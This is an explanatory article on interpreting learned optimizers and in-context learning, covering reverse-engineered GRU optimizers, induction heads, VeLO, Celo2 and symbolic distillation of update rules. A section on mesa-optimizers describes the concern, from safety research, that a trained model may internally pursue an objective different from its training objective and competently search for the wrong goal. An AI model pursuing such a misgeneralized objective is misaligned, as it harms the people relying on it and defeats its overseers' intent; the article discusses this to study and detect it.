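# Interpretability of learned optimizers and meta-learned learning rules

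## What is a learned learning algorithm, and what would count as understanding one?

A learned learning algorithm is a learning procedure produced by training rather than written by a programmer. In most machine learning, a person chooses the rule for changing a neural network in response to its errors, and training applies that rule repeatedly. But training can also produce a network that learns. Researchers have trained small networks to adjust the weights of other networks, and large language models pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt while their own weights stay fixed. The rule such a system follows is implicit in millions or billions of trained weights, and interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, try to recover it.

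### Learning at two speeds

Ordinary training works by gradient descent. A network has weights $\theta$, and a loss function $f(\theta)$ measures how badly the network does with those weights. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. One update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha_t \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

where $\alpha_t$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If a weight has a gradient of 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.2. Popular optimizers such as Adam refine the rule, for instance by averaging over past gradients (momentum), but people designed those refinements too.

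Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, put a neural network in place of the hand-written step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi)$$

Here $g$ is a learned optimizer and $\phi$ stands for its own weights, which need training in turn. For that purpose the researchers added up the losses that the target network passes through on its way down, and averaged the sum over many problems $f$:

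$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t)\right]$$

Scoring only the final loss would have matched the real goal more closely, but then only the last step would have carried any information for training $\phi$.

Training a learned optimizer involves two loops. In the inner loop, the learned optimizer trains one target network on one problem by changing $\theta$. In the outer loop, a conventional optimizer (Adam, in this case) slowly changes $\phi$ so that the inner loop works better across many problems. Meta-learning is the general name for training a system over many tasks so that it learns new tasks well.

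The learned optimizer in this study was a small LSTM (a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next) with two layers of 20 units. The researchers applied it separately to each weight of the target network, using the same $\phi$ for every weight but a separate state for each, which lets it accumulate past gradients as momentum does. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, it beat Adam and three other standard methods whose learning rates the researchers had tuned. It still beat them when the researchers ran it for 200 steps after training it on runs of 100, and when they doubled the width of the target network or added a layer. It no longer generalized when they changed the target's activation function from a sigmoid to a ReLU (which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged). Nothing in the earlier results indicated that this would happen,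 which is one practical reason to want to know what rule such a network has learned.

### Three places for a learned algorithm

A learned algorithm can be an external network that outputs weight updates, but it can also be a rule for changing synapses, the connections between neurons. Such a rule is usually local, meaning that the change in a connection depends on quantities available at its two ends. In the classic Hebbian rule, a connection grows stronger when the neurons on both sides are active together. The outer loop tunes the rule's coefficients, and the inner loop is the network's own activity, with no gradient passing back through the layers. Andrychowicz and colleagues recount that in 1990 Bengio and co-workers proposed learning simple parametric rules that avoid backpropagation, and that in 2000 Runarsson and Jonsson replaced the simple rule with a neural network.

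The third place is the activations of a network whose weights do not change. Cotter and Conwell showed in 1990 that a recurrent network with fixed weights can adapt its behaviour, because its internal state carries information forward. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the corresponding ability is in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) describes training the transformer's weights as the outer loop. In the inner loop, the model learns a particular task when it is run once, after training, on a sequence that contains the examples.

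"In-context learning" has two meanings, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other. It can mean learning a specific task, such as translation, from a few examples, or the broader fact that models predict later tokens (words and word fragments) better than earlier ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and measure the broader effect as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. A model could do well on that score by reusing names and phrases from earlier in a document, without working out any task.

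What the external optimizer, the synaptic rule and the fixed network have in common is easiest to see in a formula from Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*. They write a prediction for a new input $x$, given a set of examples $D$ from some task, as

$$f_\gamma(x, g_\phi(D))$$

The function $g$ turns the examples into something that the system can carry forward, and $f$ uses it to make predictions. In ordinary training, $g$ is gradient descent, which returns a set of weights, and nothing carries over between tasks. With a learned optimizer, $f$ has a fixed architecture and $g$ is learned. A synaptic rule is also a form of $g$, since it turns experience into weights. In in-context learning, $g$ only passes the examples along, and $f$ is a trained transformer that both learns from them and makes the prediction. In the last three cases, the outer loop adjusts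 the learned part to reduce the error on new inputs after the system has processed $D$.

The split is partly a matter of convention, as Mittal and colleagues point out, because any computation in $g$ could instead be done in $f$. It still matters a lot for interpretability. Someone who studies a learned optimizer knows where the learning algorithm is and what its inputs and outputs are. In a transformer, they note, it is hard to tell which activations hold what the model has extracted from the examples and which belong to the prediction itself, so an investigator has to locate the learning algorithm before analyzing it.

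### The parts of a transformer

Much of this research uses the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each input token has a vector, which starts as a fixed embedding of that token, and every layer adds its output to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and layers pass information to one another through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

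Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. From the vector $x_i$ at each position, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It takes the dot product of the current query with the key of each position up to the current one. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one, which determine how much each position contributes. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

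Much of the theory concerns linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The head's output then becomes, up to the output matrix,

$$\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q$$

The part in brackets is a matrix built from the context and applied to the current query, so it acts like a temporary set of weights. Adding up products of values and keys is a Hebbian rule, as von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, following earlier work by Schlag and co-workers. Synaptic rules and learning in activations are therefore less distinct than they seem.

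An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows each attention layer and acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success in understanding MLP layers than attention layers, and worked mostly with models that had no MLP layers.

They found the induction head, the best-known mechanism for in-context learning, in those attention-only models. It continues a pattern that has occurred before. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also encodes that the previous token was "cat". When "cat" comes up again, the later head uses it as a query, finds the position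 whose previous token was "cat", and copies the token there into the prediction. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and increase the probability of that token (copying). The test uses random tokens because the model cannot have memorized them.

The weights behind this behaviour can be simple too. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that a modified transformer's parameters stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training on a minimal task. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head.

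### What "mesa-optimizer" means

Much of AI safety researchers' interest in learned algorithms goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is an optimizer in this sense, and its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses in the search. The definition concerns internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer ran the search that produced it and the cap itself runs none.

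The worry is that the mesa-objective may differ from the training objective. In their toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, but they can lead to different behavior once the agent meets a blue door and a red object that is not a door. A system that searches competently for the wrong thing could do more harm than one that merely fails. Hubinger argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that defining an optimizer by its structure makes the problem tractable, since it is hard to estimate how often training will produce an optimizer without knowing what one looks like.

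A learned optimizer of the 2016 kind falls outside the term, because its designers set it the task of optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues thought the closest existing cases were reinforcement-learning agents that adapt to new environments without retraining. They conceded that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and later writers have criticized their working definition. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, observes that an attention layer might technically count as search because it scans and reweighs many inputs, which would make the definition far too broad. *Selection vs Control* objects that the definition leaves out control processes, such as thermostats, which steer toward a target without comparing alternatives.

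Meanwhile, the word "mesa-optimizer" acquired a looser use. Von Oswald and colleagues call a transformer a mesa-optimizer if it fits a model to its context by gradient descent during a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). They say in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that they chose the term to stress that training installed the procedure. The mesa-objective in that paper is the squared error of a small linear model that predicts each observation in a sequence from the one before.

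Whether this satisfies the 2019 definition is debatable. That definition counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters, so gradient descent inside a network arguably qualifies. But a layer that carries out one gradient step computes the step directly, without calculating the loss or comparing candidates. The objective is also only to fit the data in the prompt, which is very different from a preference about doors. Evidence for a mesa-optimizer in the loose sense is therefore only weak evidence that a model searches over plans, which matters for any attempt at detection.

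### Evidence that a network runs a given algorithm

A reasonable standard for understanding a learned algorithm is being able to describe it briefly and use that description to correctly predict what the network will do on new inputs and after changes to its parts. Four kinds of evidence are relevant to whether this standard is met, and they are not interchangeable.

The most common evidence that a model has learned a proposed algorithm is that the two behave alike. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues found that the error of a transformer with seven attention layers fell with context length in almost exactly the same way as the error of seven steps of their proposed algorithm. They had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the transformer, which makes the agreement stronger evidence. Still, two different algorithms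 can produce the same outputs on the tested inputs.

Researchers use probes to look for the algorithm's intermediate results. A linear probe is a linear map fitted to predict some quantity from a network's activations. If a transformer improves an estimate layer by layer, a probe for the correct answer should be more accurate at later layers, and in the same study it was. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the quantity.

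To settle that, researchers intervene on the model with methods such as ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes a component's output, often by setting it to zero. Activation patching replaces the output with the one the component produced on a different input, to test whether the model's answer changes accordingly. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used ablation to study language models learning synthetic token sequences in context. Removing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a model of 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. As a control, removing the same number of other heads at random did little or no damage.

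Interventions get harder to interpret as models grow. Olsson and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 ablations of single heads across 34 transformers. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones. Even a clean ablation shows only that a component is necessary, not what it computes.

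The most demanding test is to replace the network, or part of it, with a much smaller description and see whether anything is lost. Even a short description that reproduces the network's behaviour can leave it unclear what the algorithm is doing. Von Oswald and colleagues used the regular block structure in the trained weights of their deep linear-attention models to reduce each head from 3,200 parameters to 16, with almost no change in performance. But they found the compressed expression hard to interpret and could not match it exactly to their theory, so they went back to probes.

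## What has been found inside neural networks trained to act as optimizers?

The most detailed account of what happens inside a learned optimizer comes from Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. They trained small recurrent networks of the kind that Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced, and traced much of the networks' behaviour to techniques that people had already designed by hand. They also found a mechanism that does a familiar job in a new way. Much larger learned optimizers now exist, but researchers have mostly studied their behaviour rather than their internal mechanisms.

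### Four optimizers that receive only the gradient

Each optimizer in the study is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. As in the 2016 design, each parameter of the target problem has its own copy, whose only input is the current gradient for that parameter. It receives neither the loss nor a step count, and no information about other parameters. If $\theta$ is one parameter, $g_k$ its gradient at step $k$ and $h_k$ the internal state of the copy assigned to it, the optimizer is

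$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, g_k), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + w^\top h_{k+1}$$

The function $F$ updates the state, and the readout weights $w$ turn the new state into a change in the parameter. Momentum has the same form, but its state is a single number, the velocity, and its $F$ is linear. The GRU's state has many dimensions and its $F$ is nonlinear, so the trained weights alone show little about how it optimizes.

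The researchers trained optimizers for four tasks and analyzed the best one for each:

- Linear regression, which means minimizing $\tfrac{1}{2}\|A\theta - b\|^2$ for random $A$ and $b$.
- The Rosenbrock function, $(1-x)^2 + 100(y-x^2)^2$, a standard test with a curved valley and a single minimum. The problems differ only in their starting points.
- "Two moons", a toy classification problem in which a straight line cannot separate the two classes. The target is a network with 8,577 parameters.
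- MNIST, the classification of handwritten digits, with a convolutional network of 82,250 parameters. Only this task has noisy gradients, because each gradient comes from a random batch of 100 images.

The outer loop ran each problem for 200 steps and adjusted the optimizer to reduce the average training loss over the run. For comparison, the researchers tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam separately on every task, trying 2,500 combinations of settings for each. (RMSProp divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, and Adam combines this with momentum.)

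The learned optimizers beat all three baselines on every task when scored by average loss over the run, the measure they had been trained on. This average gives most weight to the early part of a run, when losses are large. On linear regression, the learned optimizer had the lower average because it was faster at the start, but tuned momentum kept reducing the loss late in the run and finished with a lower loss. The mechanisms described below were therefore found in optimizers whose training favored early speed.

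### Update functions

The first of the study's two tools is the update function. If the internal state $h$ stays fixed, the optimizer is just a curve that takes in a gradient and returns a change in the parameter:

$$\Delta\theta(g) = w^\top F(h, g)$$

This curve is easy to plot, however many dimensions the state has, and hand-designed methods produce recognizable shapes. Gradient descent gives a straight line through the origin, whose steepness is the learning rate. Gradient clipping, which caps the effect of very large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. Momentum shifts the line up or down. For example, after a series of positive gradients, the parameter keeps falling even if the current gradient is zero, so the line passes below the origin. RMSProp changes the line's slope without shifting it.

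The slope at $g = 0$ can serve as the effective learning rate of any optimizer in a given state. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the learned curves were always straight in the middle and bent only at the extremes, so the slope summarizes them well.

An update function is stronger evidence than a probe because it comes directly from running the network on different gradients. It shows exactly what the optimizer would have done at that moment if the gradient had been different. But it covers only one step from one state, so understanding a whole run also requires knowing how the state changes.

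### How eigenvalues become momentum

The second tool is fixed-point analysis. Fixed points are states that remain constant when the input is constant, so a state $h^*$ is a fixed point for the input $g^*$ if $F(h^*, g^*) = h^*$. The researchers found approximate fixed points numerically by minimizing $\tfrac{1}{2}\|F(h, g^*) - h\|^2$ over $h$.

Close to a fixed point, a smooth nonlinear system behaves almost like a linear one. With the gradient at zero, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state (the Jacobian), and let $b$ be the vector of derivatives with respect to the gradient. Then

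$$h_{k+1} - h^* \approx J\,(h_k - h^*) + b\,g_k$$

In this form, every unit of the network can still influence every other. The standard way to untangle them is to use the left eigenvectors of $J$, the vectors $u_j$ for which $u_j^\top J = \beta_j u_j^\top$, where the number $\beta_j$ is the eigenvalue. Multiplying the equation by $u_j^\top$, and writing $v_j = u_j^\top (h - h^*)$ and $\alpha_j = u_j^\top b$, gives

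$$v_{j,k+1} = \beta_j\, v_{j,k} + \alpha_j\, g_k$$

This is the momentum rule. The quantity $v_j$ is a velocity, $\alpha_j$ is its learning rate, and $\beta_j$ is the fraction of the velocity kept at each step. A network with $N$ units has $N$ such modes, each with its own timescale. Lucas and co-workers had already proposed a hand-designed optimizer of this form, called aggregated momentum.

Suppose that one mode has an eigenvalue of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, and that the readout passes its velocity on to the parameter at full size. A single gradient of 1 arrives, followed by zeros. The parameter moves by 0.01, then by 0.009, then by 0.0081, and so on. The total is

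$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.9} = 0.1$$

or ten times the learning rate, and about half of the movement happens in the first seven steps. With an eigenvalue of 0.99 the total would be a hundred times the learning rate, spread over a much longer period. With an eigenvalue of zero the optimizer would forget each gradient at once, as plain gradient descent does.

Part of this result follows from the mathematics alone. Close enough to a stable fixed point, almost any smooth recurrent network that receives gradients will look like a sum of momentum terms. The result is informative about whether trained optimizers spend time near fixed points and how many of the modes matter, which the mathematics does not determine.

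On the three tasks without noise, the optimizer's states converged to the same fixed point regardless of the test problem, and only one or two modes seemed to account for the dynamics around it. The states near the fixed point lay roughly along a line, and moving the state along this line shifted the update function up or down, as a change in velocity does in ordinary momentum.

The MNIST optimizer was more complicated. Its states converged to many different points along a curve, and several modes had large learning rates. Moving along the first of these modes changed the slope of the update function. Moving along the others shifted the function vertically, which the researchers interpret as momentum on several timescales.

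The best evidence for the momentum account comes from an optimizer for linear regression that performed exactly as well as tuned momentum. A single mode stood out from the rest, and its eigenvalue and learning rate matched the best momentum settings for that task, which the researchers could also derive analytically. Running this mode alone reproduced the full network's behaviour almost exactly. The network could therefore be replaced with a much smaller description, which is the most demanding test of understanding. But with further training, the network began to outperform momentum, and the researchers report no equally compact replacement for any of the optimizers that did so.

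### Clipping, schedules and adaptation

The learned update functions level off for large gradients, a soft form of gradient clipping. The threshold is similar throughout the state space, so clipping seems to be a fairly constant feature of the optimizer. Its effect depends on the size of the gradients a task produces. In linear regression, nearly all gradients fall where the update function is roughly linear. On the Rosenbrock function, a small but significant fraction are large enough to reach the flat part. The researchers suggest that clipping lets the optimizer take large steps along the valley without diverging if it lands on the steep slopes outside.

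On MNIST, the curve turns back instead of leveling off, so beyond a certain size a larger gradient produces a smaller step. The same shape appeared in several optimizers trained from different random seeds, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training. The researchers could not say what purpose it serves, if any.

Practitioners usually vary the learning rate over a run, often raising it at first and then lowering it. A recurrent optimizer can do this without a step count as input, because its state can change even when its input is zero. If a run starts away from a fixed point, the state drifts towards one along the same path every time, so its position on the path indicates how much time has passed. Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed zero gradients to their optimizers and measured the slope of the update function along this path. For linear regression and MNIST, the effective learning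 rate rose and then decayed. The drift is at right angles to the readout weights, so it changes the learning rate without moving the parameter. The Rosenbrock and two-moons optimizers showed no clear schedule.

The new mechanism adapts the optimizer's learning rate to the gradients it receives. To find it, the researchers held the gradient at a series of non-zero values and located the fixed point for each. On the three tasks without noise, these points formed an S-shaped curve, with large positive gradients at one end, large negative ones at the other and the normal resting point in the middle. Every point on the curve attracts nearby states, so when a parameter has large gradients for several consecutive steps, its state moves towards one end of the S, where the update function is shallower and the effective learning rate is lower. When the gradients shrink, the state returns to the middle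 and the learning rate recovers.

RMSProp also reduces the learning rate after large gradients. It divides the learning rate by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, so the gradient's sign doesn't affect the learning rate. In the learned version, positive and negative gradients move the state in opposite directions.

The lowest learning rate along the S-curve was close to the best fixed rate for momentum on the same task, which may help explain why the learned optimizers are faster. The researchers hypothesize that momentum must always use a rate low enough to keep training stable when an occasional large gradient arrives, whereas the learned optimizer can lower its rate for that gradient and use a higher one the rest of the time. They did not test this by removing the adaptation and measuring the loss.

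The MNIST optimizer adapts its learning rate differently. Even with zero input, it has a line of resting points along which the slope of the update function varies a lot. In terms of the momentum equation, this line corresponds to an eigenvalue of size one, so a displacement along it never decays. Each parameter's copy of the optimizer can therefore settle at its own point on the line and keep its own learning rate.

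This may explain a behaviour that appeared only on MNIST. When the researchers averaged the optimizer's states over each type of parameter in each layer, the averages followed separate paths. Biases (the constants added to each unit's input) had much lower effective learning rates than weights, and later layers had higher rates than earlier ones. The optimizer has no input that identifies the layer, but it plausibly uses the size of the gradients at the start of training, which was much larger for biases than for weights in the later layers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that the finding is correlational. The optimizer may be separating parameters by some other property that correlates with depth and type in this network.

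The study identifies parts of an algorithm, but the researchers acknowledge that they lack "a holistic picture of how these are stitched together". They report no experiments that remove clipping, the schedule or the S-curve one at a time, so how much each contributes to the optimizers' advantage is unknown. They suggested that someone might distill the mechanisms into a compact optimizer, and others have since tried this by fitting formulas.

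### Studies of the path through weight space

In the closest follow-up, *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023) studied the path that the target network takes during training, rather than the optimizer's internal state. They trained LSTM optimizers of the 2016 design on MNIST classifiers with one hidden layer of 20 units. They focused on symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same.

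In a network with ReLU units, for example, one can double all the weights and the bias leading into a unit and halve the weights leading out of it, and the output does not change. Since the loss is constant along this direction, the gradient has no component in it. For a unit with incoming weights $w_1$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $w_2$, this means that

$$w_1^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} + b\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = w_2^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}$$

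Plain gradient descent respects this constraint at every step. The learned optimizers violated it strongly at the beginning of a run, when the loss was falling fastest. Lion, an optimizer that other researchers had found by automated program search, also violated it, but more gradually. When Sobotka and colleagues retrained their optimizers with a penalty for breaking the constraint, stronger penalties produced slower optimizers. The researchers suggest that movement along directions of equal loss may bring the network to a better starting point for the next step.

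The penalty experiment intervenes on the optimizers, which the earlier study mostly did not do, but its result could have a simpler explanation. The constraint holds for the raw gradient, and an optimizer that rescales or clips each parameter's gradient separately will generally violate it as a side effect. The penalty may therefore have slowed the optimizers by discouraging rescaling and clipping, not because movement along the symmetry is useful in itself.

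Their other measurements fit the mechanisms found in 2020. Gradients computed on small batches of data contain occasional extreme values, and the learned optimizers' updates contained fewer of them, as expected from soft clipping. The first updates of a run were the largest, and their distribution then slowly approached that of Adam. The study also found that the optimizers, which had been trained on runs of 200 steps, made the loss rise after about 500 steps on two of the three target architectures. Nobody has traced this failure to an internal cause.

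### What the inputs contribute

Many later designs replaced the per-parameter recurrent network with a small MLP, largely because the recurrent network was computationally demanding. An MLP has no memory, so programmers compute running averages of the gradient and its square and feed them in as extra inputs. This changes what there is to explain, because some mechanisms that a GRU had to learn are now built into the design.

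Researchers have removed such inputs to see which matter. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) reports that momentum on several timescales and input rescaling were among the features that improved average performance across a range of test problems. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), optimizers retrained without momentum inputs failed to converge, while retraining without the step number made little difference. The failure without momentum agrees with the prominence of momentum in the GRUs. The small effect of removing the step number suggests that a schedule based on elapsed time is less important, which would fit its absence from two of the four recurrent optimizers.

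Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers*, made the most systematic comparison of inputs. Their optimizer, an MLP with four hidden units and 197 parameters, receives 39 numbers about each parameter of the target network. More inputs generally improved performance. Inputs borrowed from Adafactor, a hand-designed method that saves memory by storing averages for the rows and columns of a weight matrix, did poorly alone. With a few momentum inputs added, the optimizer performed as well as it did with full running averages of squared gradients.

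They also varied the number of hidden units from 2 to 256. Wider networks did better, with diminishing returns, but even a very narrow one beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam for which they had tried 1,000 settings. The learned part of a good optimizer can therefore be a simple function, at least when the optimizer is used on the kind of network it was trained on.

Generalization was much less predictable. Metz and colleagues trained an optimizer on a clothing-image classifier and tested it on a convolutional network for a different set of images. At first it improved on both tasks, outperforming the hand-designed methods on each. With more outer-loop training, it kept improving on the first task but got worse on the second. Part of the learned rule must have changed from a general technique to one specific to the training task. Comparing update functions from before and after the decline began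 might show what changed, but the paper reports only performance.

Like the 2020 study, *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) uses dynamical systems theory, but it does so to build stability into a learned optimizer from the start. The resulting design constraints improved performance on both the training tasks and unfamiliar ones. This approach gives some assurance about what an optimizer will do, but it doesn't explain what the optimizer has learned.

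### VeLO and Celo2

The largest learned optimizer is VeLO, which Metz, Harrison and colleagues described in *VeLO* (2022). Training it took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's specialized AI chip), which a later estimate put at roughly ten times the compute used to train the language model GPT-3. No one appears to have done reverse-engineering comparable to the 2020 study's on VeLO or any other learned optimizer built since then.

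VeLO is a learned optimizer with two levels. An LSTM with 512 units runs once for each tensor (a weight matrix or bias vector) of the target network. It receives summary statistics of the gradients, measures of whether the loss is rising or falling, and the fraction of training completed. The LSTMs for different tensors also exchange information. At each step, each LSTM generates the weights of an MLP with four hidden units per layer, and this MLP computes the update for every parameter in the tensor.

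On a benchmark of 83 tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, and more than four times faster on about half of them. Metz and colleagues investigated how it does this with experiments that treat it as a black box. They recorded its step sizes while it trained three small networks, and found that the steps grew rapidly at the start and then gradually shrank. Step sizes also differed between tasks and between tensors of the same network by as much as six orders of magnitude, a wider variation than in any hand-designed optimizer they examined. Both patterns resemble the schedule and separate layer rates of the 2020 MNIST optimizer, although nothing shows that VeLO produces them in the same way.

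They also varied the planned length of training from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and at every length the loss fell sharply just before the end. VeLO's outer loop had rewarded only the final loss, so there was no penalty for a high loss earlier in training. Optimizers trained on average loss, like those of 2020, are instead rewarded for lowering the loss early. The behaviour also depends on the user, who must tell VeLO the total number of steps in advance, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out. Metz and colleagues compared five procedures on 620 tasks, and simply letting VeLO continue past the planned end gave the worst result in 52% of cases.

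VeLO's other failures are harder to explain. It did worse than standard methods on target networks with more than about 500 million parameters, and became unreliable on runs of more than 200,000 steps. It was unstable when training a language model of 8 billion parameters, and quickly diverged when the researchers used it to train a new copy of itself. All of these cases lie far outside its training tasks, but that doesn't show which part of the rule fails. The researchers list reverse-engineering VeLO as an open question, and write that understanding what it "is actually doing is currently difficult".

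The 2020 methods would not carry over easily. One could still plot an update function for any parameter, but the curve would depend on an LSTM's state, the LSTMs of all the other tensors and about a dozen hand-computed averages. Finding fixed points, the states at which the system rests, would require freezing the input that tracks the progress of training, because it changes constantly.

More recent work has gone back to small networks. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, trained an optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. The optimizer then stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than any it had been trained on, and outperformed both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW (a widely used version of Adam).

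Celo2 handles momentum, schedules and control of the step size mostly outside its learned network, whereas the GRUs of 2020 had to learn them. The core of Celo2 is an MLP with two hidden layers of eight units. Its inputs include three momentum averages, an average of squared gradients and the Adafactor statistics, all defined by a programmer. The user chooses the learning rate and its schedule. After the MLP proposes an update for a weight matrix, a fixed procedure orthogonalizes the update, making it about equally strong in all the directions that the matrix can act on, and then rescales it to a standard size. Celo2 uses AdamW for biases and similar parameters.

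Moudgil and colleagues tested these design choices on a 30-million-parameter language model, using a simpler version of Celo2 without orthogonalization or AdamW. Lower validation loss is better.

| Version of the optimizer | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Default | 3.812 |
| 4 hidden units per layer | 4.128 |
| 32 hidden units per layer | 3.869 |
| No rescaling of the output | 3.961 |
| A second output that controls the size of the step | 3.900 |
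| No random rescaling of the training tasks | 4.417 |

A larger MLP did slightly worse than the default, and so did one that could set its own step size. The most harmful change was removing random rescaling of the target networks' parameters from the outer-loop training tasks, which made the optimizer transfer much less well to language modelling. These ablations of the recipe give no direct information about the function the MLP computes.

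The paper also compares a variant of Celo2 with Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that orthogonalizes momentum. The variant differs only in orthogonalizing the MLP's output instead, so the comparison shows the effect of replacing the learned function with plain momentum. On a language model of 124 million parameters, with learning rates tuned separately, the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon, although Celo2 was ahead for most of the run. Either the MLP computes something close to momentum, or the fixed steps that follow erase most of the difference. Plotting the learned update function could help decide between these explanations. This would be far easier than for VeLO, because Celo2's entire memory consists of running averages whose meaning is already known.

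## Can a learned update rule be rewritten as a short formula?

Hand-designed optimizers such as momentum and Adam fit in a few lines of algebra. If researchers could write a learned rule the same way, anyone could run it without the network and work out what it would do in untested cases. One way to get such a formula is symbolic distillation, which fits one to the inputs and outputs of a trained network. The other is to search among formulas directly, without training a network. Distillation can explain an existing network if the fit is good enough. A search produces a rule that is readable by construction, but someone still has to work out why it performs well.

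### Distilling a trained optimizer

In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied symbolic distillation to the 2016 LSTM optimizer and several later versions. They ran each trained optimizer on a problem and recorded 5,000 pairs of inputs and outputs. A plain formula has no internal state, so they gave it the gradients from the last 20 steps instead.

They then fitted the formula by symbolic regression, which searches for the form of an equation as well as its coefficients. The program keeps 200 candidate equations built from arithmetic, powers, roots, exponentials and functions that flatten out for large inputs, such as tanh. In each round it makes random changes, such as swapping an operator, deleting a term or altering a constant, and keeps the equations that fit best. After 300 rounds it returns equations of different complexity. The complexity score depends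 on the number and kinds of operators and inputs in the equation.

As a check, the researchers distilled optimizers whose formulas they already knew. The search recovered plain gradient descent exactly. For momentum with a decay of 0.6, the correct weights on successively older gradients are 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13. The search returned 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12, plus a small spurious term.

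From an LSTM optimizer trained on handwritten digits, they obtained the following rule, where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and the $c_i$ are fitted constants:

$$\Delta\theta_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\mathrm{asinh}(t)}\left[\mathrm{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i \tanh(g_{t-i})\Big) - 1\right]$$

The expression in square brackets always lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when its argument is positive, so it sets the step's direction and caps its size. The sum over past gradients acts like momentum. The factor in front is a learning-rate schedule that limits the step to 0.013 at the start, about 0.001 after 10 steps and about 0.00016 after 100. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had already found the cap, momentum and learning-rate schedule, among other mechanisms, by dynamical analysis. The LSTM receives no step count, so the $t$ in the formula presumably represents a gradual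 drift of its internal state.

### How good the fit is

The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the formula reproduces. Zheng and colleagues report $R^2$ for two problems: a bumpy mathematical function with ten variables and a small digit classifier.

| Rule distilled | $R^2$, function | $R^2$, digits |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Adam | 0.25 | 0.31 |
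| LSTM optimizer of 2016 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Later LSTM with Adam-style inputs | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Smaller LSTM with further inputs | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The formulas for the 2016 optimizer miss about half of what it does. A short formula may still exist, since the search did even worse on Adam, which has one. (On gradients from a larger network, the score for Adam was 0.89.) A poor fit may therefore reflect the limits of the search or the 20-step window rather than the complexity of the rule.

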